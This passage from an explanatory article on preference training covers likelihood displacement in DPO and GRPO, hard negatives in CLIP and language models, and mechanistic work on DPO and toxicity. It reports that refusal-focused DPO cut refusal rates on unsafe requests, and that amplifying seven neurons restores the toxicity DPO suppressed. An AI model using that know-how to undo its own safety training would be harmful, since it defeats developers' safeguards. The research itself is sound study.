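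Training also adjusts the tokens' lists, which raises the preferred token's probability, so displacement occurs only when the opposing effect through $h$ is stronger. Razin and colleagues proved that the downward pressure on the preferred token grows with $\langle W_{y^+}, W_{y^-}\rangle$, which is large when the model represents the two tokens similarly. The pressure also depends on how the lists of other likely tokens align with $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$.

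### A score for risky pairs

In longer answers, the model has a representation at every position. Razin and colleagues add up those of the preferred answer to get $H^+$ and those of the rejected answer to get $H^-$. They then define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

The first term estimates how much pushing down the rejected answer also lowers the preferred one. The second estimates how much pushing up the preferred answer raises it. Suppose $H^+$ is (3, 1). A rejected answer with the sum (1, 3) gives a score of 6 − 10 = −4. One with the sum (4, 1) gives 13 − 10 = 3, so it is more likely to lower the preferred answer.

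To derive the score, Razin and colleagues assumed that training can adjust every representation freely, and they set a set of varying weights all to 1. They therefore tested the score on real models. They took groups of 512 pairs with low, medium and high scores from UltraFeedback and trained a model on each group. The higher the score, the more probability the preferred answers lost, though they gained probability in the lowest-scoring group.

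Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other and the similarity of their final representations, did not predict displacement. Answers that share few words can evidently still interfere with each other if the model represents them alike. The same pair can therefore be harmful for one model and safe for another.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues next tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. The researchers ranked refusals above non-refusals and used a reward model to pick the better answer when both were of the same kind. For more than 70 percent of the requests, both answers were refusals.

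After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4 percent of the requests it had trained on, down from 74.4 percent. The rate for Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent, and both models also refused far fewer of the requests held back for testing. The only aim of this training was refusal, so the drop was not the loss of safety that developers often accept in exchange for helpfulness. How the reward model ranked answers doesn't explain the drop either, because choosing at random between answers of the same kind gave similar results.

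The likely explanation is the same as in the "No" and "Never" experiment. In most pairs, both answers were refusals, and pushing down the rejected one also pushed down the preferred one, which made compliant answers more likely. Both models also refused less when trained only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of non-refusals.

Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after adjusting the scores for length, since longer rejected answers tend to score higher whatever their content. Training on these pairs raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term on the preferred answers to the DPO loss also prevented the drop in refusals, but raised them less than the filter did. The filter discards 95 percent of the pairs. Keeping up to 15 percent still worked, but refusal rates fell again with larger shares.

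Most of the high-scoring pairs contained two answers of the same kind, so a developer could probably have removed many of them using the refusal labels alone. The problem also didn't occur with better data, even without a filter. When the researchers used answers from a variety of models, with labels from human raters, the preferred answers became more likely.

These results complicate the earlier advice to add ties, which are pairs of similar answers labelled at random, to the training data. The tests of that method mostly measured whether a model picked the better of two given options. In the refusal experiment, where ties made up a much larger share of the data, they changed the answers the model wrote itself. A developer who adds ties should therefore check both the model's choices between given options and the answers it writes.

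### Wrong rankings that survive training

The DPO loss can also fall while the model still assigns a higher probability to the rejected answer than to the preferred one. Suppose the frozen copy gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −20. If training changes these to −45 and −35, the gap improves by 20 and the loss is 0.13, as in the first example. But the rejected answer is still about 22,000 times as likely as the preferred one.

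Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, calculated how low the loss must go to correct such a pair. If the frozen copy's log-probability for the rejected answer is higher by $c$, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only when

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

For the pair above, $c$ is 30, so the loss would have to fall below 0.05 to put the two answers in the right order. The loss starts at 0.69 for every pair, so the average can look good while many pairs remain in the wrong order.

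Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred answer the higher probability. Most of the preference-tuned models they tested scored below 60 percent on common datasets. On one dataset, four well-known models scored 40 to 42 percent, or 53 to 54 percent after adjusting for the lower probabilities of longer answers. Chen and colleagues also trained a Pythia model with DPO and followed individual pairs. When the model's loss on new data was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the pairs it had initially ranked wrongly.

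Low ranking accuracy doesn't always mean a model writes bad answers, because it may rarely write either answer in a pair. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and the quality of the model's own answers improved together early in training, but later quality declined while ranking accuracy kept rising.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, traced the problem to an assumption behind DPO. Its derivation starts from a model that balances a reward for good answers against staying close to the frozen copy. If the wrong answer is much more likely than the right one under the frozen copy, it can remain more likely even with the best balance. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the frozen copy, they estimated that this happens for 45.5 percent of pairs in a common dataset. The typical difference in reward was so small that the final order depended almost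 entirely on which answer was already more likely under the frozen copy.

Their remedy requires a larger improvement before the loss becomes small, so training keeps pushing the model to correct badly ranked pairs. It raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult chat requests, from 28.9 percent with DPO to 32.6 percent. On another chat test, the gain was only about half a point. The benefit was larger when they deliberately made the frozen copy worse by first training it on rejected answers.

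Researchers disagree about where to direct the effort. *FocalPO* (2025) accepts that DPO can't correct badly ranked pairs and concentrates on those that the model already ranks correctly. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, do the opposite and push harder on pairs in the wrong order. On UltraFeedback pairs like those in training, their method ranked 77 to 84 percent correctly across four models, compared with 65 to 82 percent for DPO. (The 2024 figures for UltraFeedback aren't comparable, because Chen and colleagues required the model to put four answers in the right order.)

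However, much of this ability may depend on style. RM-Bench tests this by varying the style of right and wrong answers. A Mistral model trained with DPO ranked 89.8 percent of pairs correctly when the better answer also had the better style, but only 18.7 percent when it had the worse style. Guessing would give 50 percent. AMaPO raised the lower score to 25.4 percent, and neither it nor two other recent methods exceeded 26 percent with any of the four models. The newer methods correct more rankings than DPO, but the models still usually favor the answer with the better style when style conflicts with content.

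### Right steps in wrong solutions

Reinforcement learning can also lower the probability of right answers when wrong attempts share steps with them. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied this in GRPO in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. For each mathematics problem, they started from the same model, made a single update on eight attempts, and measured how the probability of the correct attempts changed. For some problems, that probability barely rose or even fell, which they call lazy likelihood displacement.

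When the update was repeated without the push down, correct attempts generally gained much more, often several times as much. The smallest gains came from problems where the wrong attempts were nearly right or had the right answer in the wrong format.

In one problem, a model has to count the odd prime numbers below 30. The correct attempt lists the primes, lists the odd numbers, finds nine numbers in both lists and answers 9. The wrong attempt lists the same primes but stops its list of odd numbers at 27, so it misses 29 and answers 8. GRPO penalises the whole wrong attempt, including its correct list of primes. The correct attempt has similar representations at these steps, so the penalty makes it less likely too.

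To find the tokens responsible, Deng and colleagues give each token $k'$ of a wrong attempt a score:

$$s_{k'} = \sum_{i}\sum_{k} \alpha_{k,k'}\,\big\langle h^{+}_{i,k},\, h^{-}_{k'}\big\rangle$$

The sums run over all tokens $k$ of all correct attempts $i$, and $\alpha_{k,k'}$ measures how similar the model's prediction errors are at the two positions. Pushing down a token with a high score would also push down the correct attempts. In the prime-number problem, words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection" had high scores. The method then reduces or removes the penalty on high-scoring tokens. Nobody has to mark the correct steps, because the method computes the scores by comparing the wrong attempt with the correct ones.

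In the single-update test, removing these penalties made the correct attempts gain more on every problem, while removing the same number at random helped only a little. In full training runs with models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, the method raised average scores on five mathematics tests by 0.8 to 2.4 points over GRPO. These gains are less certain because some of the tests are very small. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one extra problem out of 30 accounts for most of the improvement.

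Training the same model on correct attempts alone did worse, averaging 39.8 percent, compared with 41.1 for GRPO and 41.9 for GRPO with lighter penalties on selected tokens. Penalizing wrong attempts therefore still helped overall, even though it held down the probability of some correct ones.

### Search agents that collapse

The damage can build up when a model works in several stages. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, studies models that learn to answer questions with a search engine. The model writes a search query, reads the results, then searches again or answers. GRPO scores only the final answer, so a wrong answer also counts against the queries.

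At first, the model's rewards rose while the probability of its correct attempts stayed about the same. From about step 60, that probability declined slowly, although rewards were still rising. After about step 120, it dropped sharply, the updates became very large and training collapsed. By step 140, the first search in about 60 percent of the wrong attempts found the same documents as a correct attempt had. Training was therefore penalising many good queries because of what came after them. The first queries lost probability faster than the later steps, and eventually the model wrote random tokens in their place.

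The process reinforces itself because unlikely tokens get a stronger push. As the model's attempts become less likely, each wrong attempt has more effect on the right ones that resemble it. Search results make this worse because they are unfamiliar to the model, which lowers the probability of whatever it writes next.

Deng and colleagues added a penalty for lowering the probability of any attempt with an average or better score. For each query or answer in such an attempt, the penalty is

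$$\sum_k \max\big(0,\; \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_k) - \log \pi_\theta(y_k)\big)$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model before the update. It applies only if the query or answer as a whole has become less likely, and then only to the tokens that lost probability. Ordinary GRPO collapsed within 300 steps with all four models they tried, while training with the penalty remained stable. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters answered 48.0 percent of questions correctly on average, compared with 35.0 percent for the best version that ordinary GRPO had produced before collapsing. For a smaller model, the score rose only from 31.2 to 36.0 percent. It reached 44.0 when the researchers relaxed the protection of final answers, which encouraged the model to search more.

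Limiting drops in probability might stabilize many kinds of unstable training, so this success doesn't prove that displacement caused the collapse. But the timing supports that explanation, because correct attempts were already losing probability while rewards were still rising.

A model that had learned why an attempt failed would keep the good query and change the answer, so an update that pushes both down has not isolated the error. Filtering the pairs, sparing selected tokens and protecting good attempts all reduce the damage by shielding what right and wrong answers have in common, but they don't identify what is wrong with the rest. This makes it harder to train on closely matched answers, because pushing one down can easily lower the other if the model represents them alike.

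## Do hard negatives teach the difference that matters?

Pushing down a wrong answer can also push down a right answer that closely resembles it, but many researchers choose closely matched pairs on purpose. If a wrong answer differs from a right one in only one respect, that difference must cause the error, and nobody has to explain it. Such a wrong answer is called a hard negative. For Alice's apples, a hard negative could copy the right solution but change the last step from "5 − 1 = 4" to "5 + 1 = 6".

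### Winston's near misses

The idea is much older than language models. *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (Winston, 1970) describes a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from scenes of toy blocks. Winston explained the steps in *Learning*, a later lecture at MIT. The teacher first shows an arch, with one block lying across two upright ones, and the program stores it as a small network of relations. The teacher then shows a scene that is not an arch, differing only in that the uprights don't support the top, and the program changes "supports" to "must support". When the uprights touch each other in another scene that is not an arch, the program adds "must not touch".

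Winston called these wrong examples near misses, and they narrow the program's concept of an arch. The lesson also includes right examples that look different, which widen the concept. For example, an arch with a red top instead of a white one teaches the program that the top can be either colour. This arch is an early case of a hard positive, a right example that differs in form but keeps its meaning.

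The program could learn from a single near miss because it started with a fixed vocabulary of relations, such as support and contact. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert described it in a 1971 progress report that includes *Vision and Description*. They stressed that such programs begin with many built-in ideas, and contrasted them with programs that learn, as language models do today, by adjusting numbers that have no meaning individually.

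Even with a built-in vocabulary, the method needed a teacher who knew how the program represented a concept and chose examples to suit, as McLure, Friedman and Forbus (2015) point out in *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses*. Their program finds near misses itself by looking for similar training examples with different labels. This raised its best accuracy at recognising features such as straits and peninsulas on a computer game's map from 62 to 77 percent. Because each map example contained about 60 facts, a pair could differ in many ways at once, so the program had to discard any condition that later examples contradicted.

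A person sees one difference between "5 − 1 = 4" and "5 + 1 = 6", but a neural network may register several. The operation, the result and two tokens have changed, and the new step may be less typical of the solutions in the training data. Penalizing any one of these differences would be enough to separate the pair. A hard negative therefore isolates the cause only if the learner represents the difference as the teacher intended.

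### Features that a contrast leaves out

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in contrastive learning, which trains an encoder, a network that turns an input such as a picture into a list of numbers. Inputs that belong together, such as two altered copies of one photograph, should get similar lists, and other inputs should get different ones. A common way to train for this is the InfoNCE loss:

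$$-\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum_i e^{s_i^-/\tau}}$$

Here $s^+$ is the similarity between an input and its partner, and $s_i^-$ is its similarity to negative example $i$. The formula is the softmax function again, with similarities in place of logits. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the hardest negatives count. If one negative has a similarity of 0.8 and another 0.3, the push on the first is 2.7 times as strong when $\tau$ is 0.5 and 148 times as strong when $\tau$ is 0.1.

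In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved, for a simplified setting with very many negatives, that an encoder can solve this task without learning all the useful features. For any given feature, an encoder that captures it and one that ignores it completely can both reach the lowest possible loss. They call the second case feature suppression.

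They also trained 33 encoders on artificial pictures, each with one of ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Encoders with a lower loss tended to be better at colour but worse at shape and texture. Colour is easy to pick up and apparently served as a shortcut.

When Robinson and colleagues made the negatives harder, by lowering the temperature or sampling more similar ones, the encoders represented shape and texture better but colour worse. A second proof explains why. Suppose training compares red objects only with red objects and blue ones only with blue ones. The encoder then does best by spreading the red objects over all the available space according to shape and texture, and doing the same with the blue ones, so an object's position no longer reveals its colour. When the objects being compared all share a feature, the encoder has to use other features to tell them apart and has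 no reason to keep the shared one.

This is a problem for near misses, which hold almost everything constant. Robinson and colleagues propose training on each comparison twice, once as it is and once after shifting the encoded examples to make the features the model is using less helpful. This reduced suppression without the same trade-off.

*Reducing Predictive Feature Suppression in Resource-Constrained Contrastive Image-Caption Retrieval* (Bleeker, Yates and de Rijke, 2022) gives a simple example of what goes wrong when wrong answers are too easy to rule out. If a small training batch contains one picture of a kitten and one of a dog, an encoder can match both to their captions using only the words "kitten" and "dog". It doesn't need the rest of the captions in training, even if a later test depends on them.

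### Brown, blue and chestnut grass

CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well a caption fits an image. Contrastive training taught it to tell an image's caption from those of other images. Few of those other captions differ from the right one by only a word or two, so CLIP could mostly succeed by matching the things a caption mentions to the things in the image. On tests with hard negatives, it often failed to distinguish captions such as "a brown dog holding a white frisbee" from versions with the colours swapped. Several groups then fine-tuned CLIP on hard negatives, and its scores on these tests rose.

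Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, checked whether the improved models also recognised changes that leave the meaning intact. One of their images shows brown grass. The table gives the scores of CLIP, of a version fine-tuned with hard negatives, and of their own version, fine-tuned with hard negatives and hard positives:

| Caption | CLIP | Hard negatives | Hard negatives and hard positives |
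|---|---|---|---|
| brown grass (original) | 0.236 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| blue grass (hard negative) | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| chestnut grass (hard positive) | 0.249 | 0.134 | 0.241 |

CLIP ranks "blue grass" slightly above the correct caption, "brown grass". Training on hard negatives corrects the order, so the model would pass a test with only these two captions. But the synonym "chestnut grass" drops from first place to last. Training lowers its score by 0.115, compared with 0.097 for "blue grass" and 0.084 for "brown grass".

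To see how common this was, Kamath and colleagues collected 56,191 images, each with one hard negative caption and one hard positive caption in addition to the original. For about half of the images, the new captions replace a word or phrase. The original "cutting board next to pan" becomes "cutting board far from pan" in the hard negative and "cutting board near pan" in the hard positive. For the rest, they swap phrases. "The crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open cat and the crouched door" in the hard negative and "the open door and the crouched cat" in the hard positive.

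They compared CLIP with seven versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on hard negatives. The usual test requires only that the original caption score higher than the hard negative. The stricter test requires both right captions to score higher. The table shows the percentage of images that pass, for CLIP, for the fine-tuned version with the largest drop (DAC-LLM), and for models that Kamath and colleagues trained:

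| Model | Replacement, usual test | Replacement, stricter test | Swap, usual test | Swap, stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 60.5 | 49.6 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 | 72.0 | 61.1 |
| Hard negatives only | 73.9 | 55.7 | 74.3 | 60.5 |
| Hard negatives and hard positives | 69.0 | 58.0 | 73.2 | 61.1 |
| The same, swaps only | 63.9 | 51.6 | 73.0 | 61.9 |
| The same, replacements only | 70.9 | 59.0 | 69.7 | 55.6 |
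| Guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| People | 97 | 97 | 100 | 100 |

On the stricter test, CLIP's accuracy fell by 12.9 points on average, and DAC-LLM's fell by 38.7 points on replacements. These drops exaggerate the problem somewhat, because a model that guessed at random would also lose 16.7 points. A fairer comparison includes only the images for which the original caption scores higher than the hard negative. DAC-LLM scored the hard positive below the hard negative for 44 percent of these images, compared with 24 percent for CLIP. Guessing would give 33 percent, so the fine-tuned DAC-LLM did worse than chance on this measure.

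Hard negatives did teach these models something. Five of the seven fine-tuned versions beat CLIP on the stricter replacement test, and six beat it on the swap test. But the usual test greatly overstated the gain. On replacements, DAC-LLM improved by 26 points in the usual test and by only 2 in the stricter one.

Kamath and colleagues attribute the damage to the training data, in which every altered caption is wrong. A model can lower its loss by giving a low score to any caption that looks altered, whether or not the meaning has changed. Hard negatives alone can't reveal this shortcut, because it fits them as well as the right rule does. The average scores on replacements are consistent with this explanation. CLIP gave hard positives 0.229 and hard negatives 0.226, while DAC-LLM gave them 0.131 and 0.134.

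They also suggest, on weaker evidence, that the shortcut carries over from one type of change to the other. The two models trained only on swapped or shuffled words ranked one right caption above the hard negative and the other below it for about 21 percent of the replacement images, compared with 23 percent for CLIP.

### Adding changes that don't matter

To build their own training data, Kamath and colleagues had a language model write a hard positive for each of 591,753 captions. With the originals and an equal number of hard negatives, the dataset had 1,775,259 captions. Hard positives work much like ties in preference training, since both show the model that some differences don't matter.

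Training on both hard positives and hard negatives raised accuracy on the stricter test by 2.3 points for replacements and 0.6 points for swaps, compared with hard negatives alone. The average scores for replacements also look better, at 0.232 for originals, 0.231 for hard positives and 0.220 for hard negatives. But the model still failed the stricter test, which people find almost effortless, on about two images in five. When the researchers trained on hard positives alone, the model learned the opposite shortcut, that small changes never matter, and its accuracy on the stricter test was about 50 percent for both types of change.

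Learning from one type of change also didn't transfer well to the other. A model trained only on positive and negative swaps scored 51.6 percent on the stricter replacement test, compared with 58.0 percent for a model trained on both types. A model trained only on replacements scored 55.6 percent on swaps, compared with 61.1 percent for training on both. A model can learn that the order of two phrases around "and" doesn't matter without learning that chestnut is a shade of brown. If the examples had taught models to compare meanings in general, training on one type should have helped more with the other.

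Ordinary paraphrases didn't solve the problem either. One of the seven earlier methods, SVLC, has a version that adds paraphrased captions to the training data. That version scored about the same as the one without paraphrases on the stricter replacement test (45.0 percent against 44.5) and much lower on swaps (45.4 against 61.6). Kamath and colleagues suggest that paraphrases usually differ from the original in many ways at once, so they don't show the model which small changes are harmless.

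*Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes hard negatives that contain the same words as the right caption in a different order, and combines them with several differently worded right captions. A model can't distinguish such a negative from the original caption by checking for particular words, but it could still look for odd word order.

Making hard negatives in bulk also risks labelling true captions as wrong, because a small change to a caption may leave it true. *Decoupled Global-Local Alignment for Improving Compositional Understanding* (2025) describes a set of 2.07 million hard negatives, five for each original caption, that a language model wrote under instructions designed to avoid this. Searching existing data for hard negatives carries the same risk. Bleeker and colleagues note that COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs,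 contains many similar images, so a caption treated as wrong in training may describe the picture accurately.

### Near misses for a language model

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, tested near misses on multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned one copy of a language model on questions with right answers, and a second copy on questions with wrong answers. Both copies learned by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so the second became *more* likely to give wrong answers. To choose between options, the combined model compares the two log-probabilities:

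$$\text{score}(y) = \log \pi^{\text{right}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi^{\text{wrong}}(y \mid x)$$

Suppose the first copy gives Alice's answer "6" a probability of 0.4 and "4" a probability of 0.3, while the second gives them 0.5 and 0.1. The ratios are 0.8 for "6" and 3 for "4", so the combined model outputs "4", although the first copy alone would have output "6".

They tested mainly Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The model answered 60.0 percent correctly before fine-tuning, 66.3 percent after fine-tuning on right answers, and 81.2 percent with the second copy added. Most of the gain came from doubling the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128, which added nearly 15 points. Doubling the number of right answers added less than one point on average. Replacing the first copy with the original model made little difference, so fine-tuning on right answers was hardly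 necessary.

Hamdan and Yuret then varied how plausible the wrong answers were. For a question about which substance is a compound, where the right answer is table salt, the near miss was "salt water", another option for the same question. An irrelevant answer was "reduce the energy requirements", from a different science question, and an unrelated one was "is playing the piano", from a test about everyday activities. Near misses worked best, but even unrelated answers raised accuracy to about 70 percent, higher than fine-tuning on right answers did.

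Part of the benefit therefore doesn't come from information about mistakes. One possible reason is that some answers are likely after almost any question because their wording is common. A copy trained on unrelated text would also give these answers a high probability, so subtracting its score removes an advantage unrelated to being right. Style may also explain some of the gain on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, where accuracy rose from 83.2 to 96.3 percent. A language model wrote the wrong endings in that test, and the second copy could have learned to recognise its writing.

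On new questions, the second copy gave higher probability to the wrong options than before and lower probability to the right ones, although its fine-tuning had included no right answers. This is the clearest sign that near misses taught something about error. Hamdan and Yuret argue that the original model must already have contained the scientific knowledge, because a few hundred wrong answers can't have supplied it. Zhu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about training on wrong attempts in mathematics.

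This design also avoids the side effects described earlier. No training update pushes any answer down, so there is no squeezing effect and a near miss can't make the right answer less likely. The subtraction happens only when the combined model scores the options. However, the combined model can't easily write text. The results show that near misses help a model choose between given answers, which is a different ability from producing the right one, as the experiment with routes through a network showed.

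### Convincing wrong solutions

Di, Han and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to models that write their own solutions, in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*. They first trained a separate model to write wrong solutions to mathematics problems that looked right. Its reward in reinforcement learning was

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \lambda_r\, q + \lambda_c\, c & \text{if the format is right and the answer wrong} \\ \lambda_c\, c & \text{if the format and the answer are both right} \\ -1 & \text{if the format is wrong} \end{cases}$$

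where $q$ is a reward model's score for the quality of the solution, $c$ is another model's rating of the reasoning, and $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_c$ are weights. In one example, the reward model scored the resulting wrong solution at 3.34, above a correct one at 3.21. An ordinary wrong attempt got −3.13.

They then took models that had already gone through reinforcement learning and applied DPO, with the model's own right solutions as the preferred answers. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests and two science tests. (Di and colleagues print lower averages, apparently because they divided the sum of the seven scores by eight.)

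| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| DPO with ordinary wrong attempts | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| DPO with convincing wrong solutions | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

DPO with convincing wrong solutions worked better than DPO with ordinary ones for all three models. But it improved on reinforcement learning alone by at most 0.6 points on average, and results on individual tests were mixed. The larger Qwen model gained 4.8 points on ARC and lost 3.5 on GPQA, a harder science test. It is more certain that DPO with ordinary wrong solutions made all three models worse on average.

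The two kinds of wrong solution also tended to contain different errors. According to an automatic classification, most ordinary attempts failed because of faulty logic, while the convincing ones more often relied on a false fact or the wrong theorem within a coherent argument. The models may have benefited from seeing different errors as well as subtler ones. As with captions, the hard negatives had to be wrong. When Di and colleagues removed that requirement from the reward and trained the original Qwen model on the results, its average on the mathematics tests fell from 33.3 to 27.0 percent. With the requirement, it rose to 34.5 percent.

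### How much the preferred answer matters

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reached a different conclusion about rejected answers. They collected five answers to each prompt from existing datasets and other models, and a reward model ranked them from best to worst. They then trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on different combinations. The table gives results for prompts from UltraFeedback. The chat score is the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, and the mathematics score is accuracy on GSM8K:

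| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Chat | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before DPO) | | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 80.8 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 80.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 79.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |

Improving the preferred answer from low to best raised the chat score by 10.7 points. Changing the rejected answer moved the score by only 2.9 points, and it was lowest when the rejected answers were closest in quality to the preferred ones. In another comparison, Pan and colleagues kept the preferred answers the same and varied only the quality gap between the two answers, which changed the score by 0.8 to 1.4 points. In mathematics, neither answer's quality mattered much.

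Their theory helps to explain when rejected answers should matter. If the preferred and rejected answers come independently from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the model with the lowest DPO loss satisfies

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

This contains the same kind of ratio that Hamdan and Yuret computed with two copies of a model. Pan and colleagues point out that changing the rejected answers has little effect if the change affects only answers that are very rare among the preferred ones. Replacing a terrible chat reply with a poor one is often such a change.

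The choice of rejected answers can make a large difference when a near miss sometimes appears among the preferred answers. Suppose the frozen copy answers Alice's problem with 4, the right answer, in 50 percent of cases, with 6, the sign error, in 40 percent, and with nonsense in 10 percent. The preferred answers contain 70 percent fours, 25 percent sixes that a careless grader let through, and 5 percent nonsense. The rejected answers contain 10 percent fours, and $\beta$ is 1. If the other rejected answers are 80 percent sixes and 10 percent nonsense, the formula gives the right answer a probability of 95 percent. If they are 10 percent sixes and 80 percent nonsense, the same preferred answers give the right answer only 78 percent and the sign error 22 percent.

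The studies also used "wrong" in different senses. In the science questions and mathematics problems, a wrong answer is false. In the chat data, a rejected answer is just one that a reward model scored lower than the preferred answer, so a high-quality rejected answer may contain no mistake. Such an answer is close to the preferred one but may not be a near miss in Winston's sense, because it may have no single fault.

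The experiments also differed in how much the model could learn from the preferred answers. Di and colleagues used solutions that the model had written itself, so it could learn little by imitating them. In the chat experiment, the best answers came from outside the model and were far better than what it usually wrote. Supervised fine-tuning on those answers, with no rejected answers, raised the chat score from 12.7 to 35.8.

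DPO reached 37.6 with the same preferred answers when the rejected ones were fresh samples from the model in training. Pan and colleagues prove that this setting is almost equivalent to supervised fine-tuning when $\beta$ is small. Every pair then has nearly the same weight, and the average direction of the push on the model's own samples is

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$$

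because the probabilities always add up to one. The pushes down cancel, and only the push up on the preferred answers remains. But this holds for samples that nobody has checked, with good and bad answers mixed together. Once a checker selects only the wrong ones, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the sum no longer covers every answer and the pushes don't cancel.

None of the three language-model studies included training examples that would stop a model from relying on incidental differences between right and wrong answers. In the experiments by Di and colleagues, one model wrote the preferred solutions and a specially trained model wrote the convincing wrong ones, so the model being trained could also have told the two groups apart by any habit of the second model. Adding correct solutions in the second model's style to the preferred answers would make that shortcut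 useless.

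## What changes inside a model that has learned to avoid an answer?

A model that has learned the cause of an error and a model that has learned a shortcut can give the same answers, so researchers have also looked for differences inside the network. Each layer of a language model reads a list of numbers, called activations, and adds its own results to them. The model calculates its logits from the final list. Researchers can read the activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the text, such as whether it is toxic (insulting, obscene or hateful). A typical probe is a direction, and the further the activations lie along it, the more likely the text is to be toxic. Researchers can also change activations while the model runs, either by adding or subtracting a direction (steering) or by replacing some activations with values recorded from another run or another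 model (activation patching).

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about toxicity, but the model may not use it. If subtracting the probe's direction from the activations makes the output less toxic, the model does depend on that direction in some way, but this doesn't show that it understands what is wrong with an insult. A direction estimated from toxic comments could represent hostility, swear words or a mixture of the two, and separating them requires examples in which one occurs without the other.

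### Routing around toxic text

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how DPO makes GPT-2 Medium less toxic. They created 24,576 pairs of continuations for sentences from Wikipedia. The preferred continuations were the model's ordinary ones, and they produced the rejected ones by using a probe to push the model toward toxic text. DPO reduced the model's score on an automatic toxicity measure from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke extremely toxic text.

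They concentrated on the feed-forward layers, which contain about 98,000 neurons in this model. Each neuron has an input pattern $k_i$ and an output vector $v_i$, and a layer adds

$$\sum_i m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = g\big(\langle k_i, h\rangle\big)$$

to the activations $h$. The function $g$ lets large positive values through and reduces negative ones to almost zero, so a neuron is active when $h$ matches its input pattern. Lee and colleagues looked for neurons whose output vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. One of them makes words such as "idiots", "stupid" and "smug" more likely, and another promotes "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

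DPO barely changed these neurons or any other parameters, but many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in the activations, which Lee and colleagues call an offset. The shifted activations matched the toxic neurons' input patterns less well, so the neurons became less active. After "You are such a piece of", the most likely next word changed from a swear word to "work", but the swear word was still the third most likely. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the ability to write toxic text without removing it.

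To test this, they multiplied the input patterns of seven toxic neurons by ten. Suppose a prompt originally matched one of these patterns with a value of 2, and the offset reduced this to 0.2. Multiplying the pattern by ten restores the value to 2. After this change, the model's toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level, and its general language quality didn't suffer.

This is good evidence that the ability survived, but weaker evidence that DPO works by making those particular neurons less active, since amplifying them would probably make any version of the model more toxic.

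### Many small shifts

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured how much the toxic neurons contribute. They trained four models with DPO on the same pairs. In each original model, they then set the 256 neurons most aligned with a toxicity probe to their average activations after DPO, and left everything else alone. If DPO worked mainly through these neurons, this patch should have produced most of its effect. The table gives toxicity scores from a different automatic scorer, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones:

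| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

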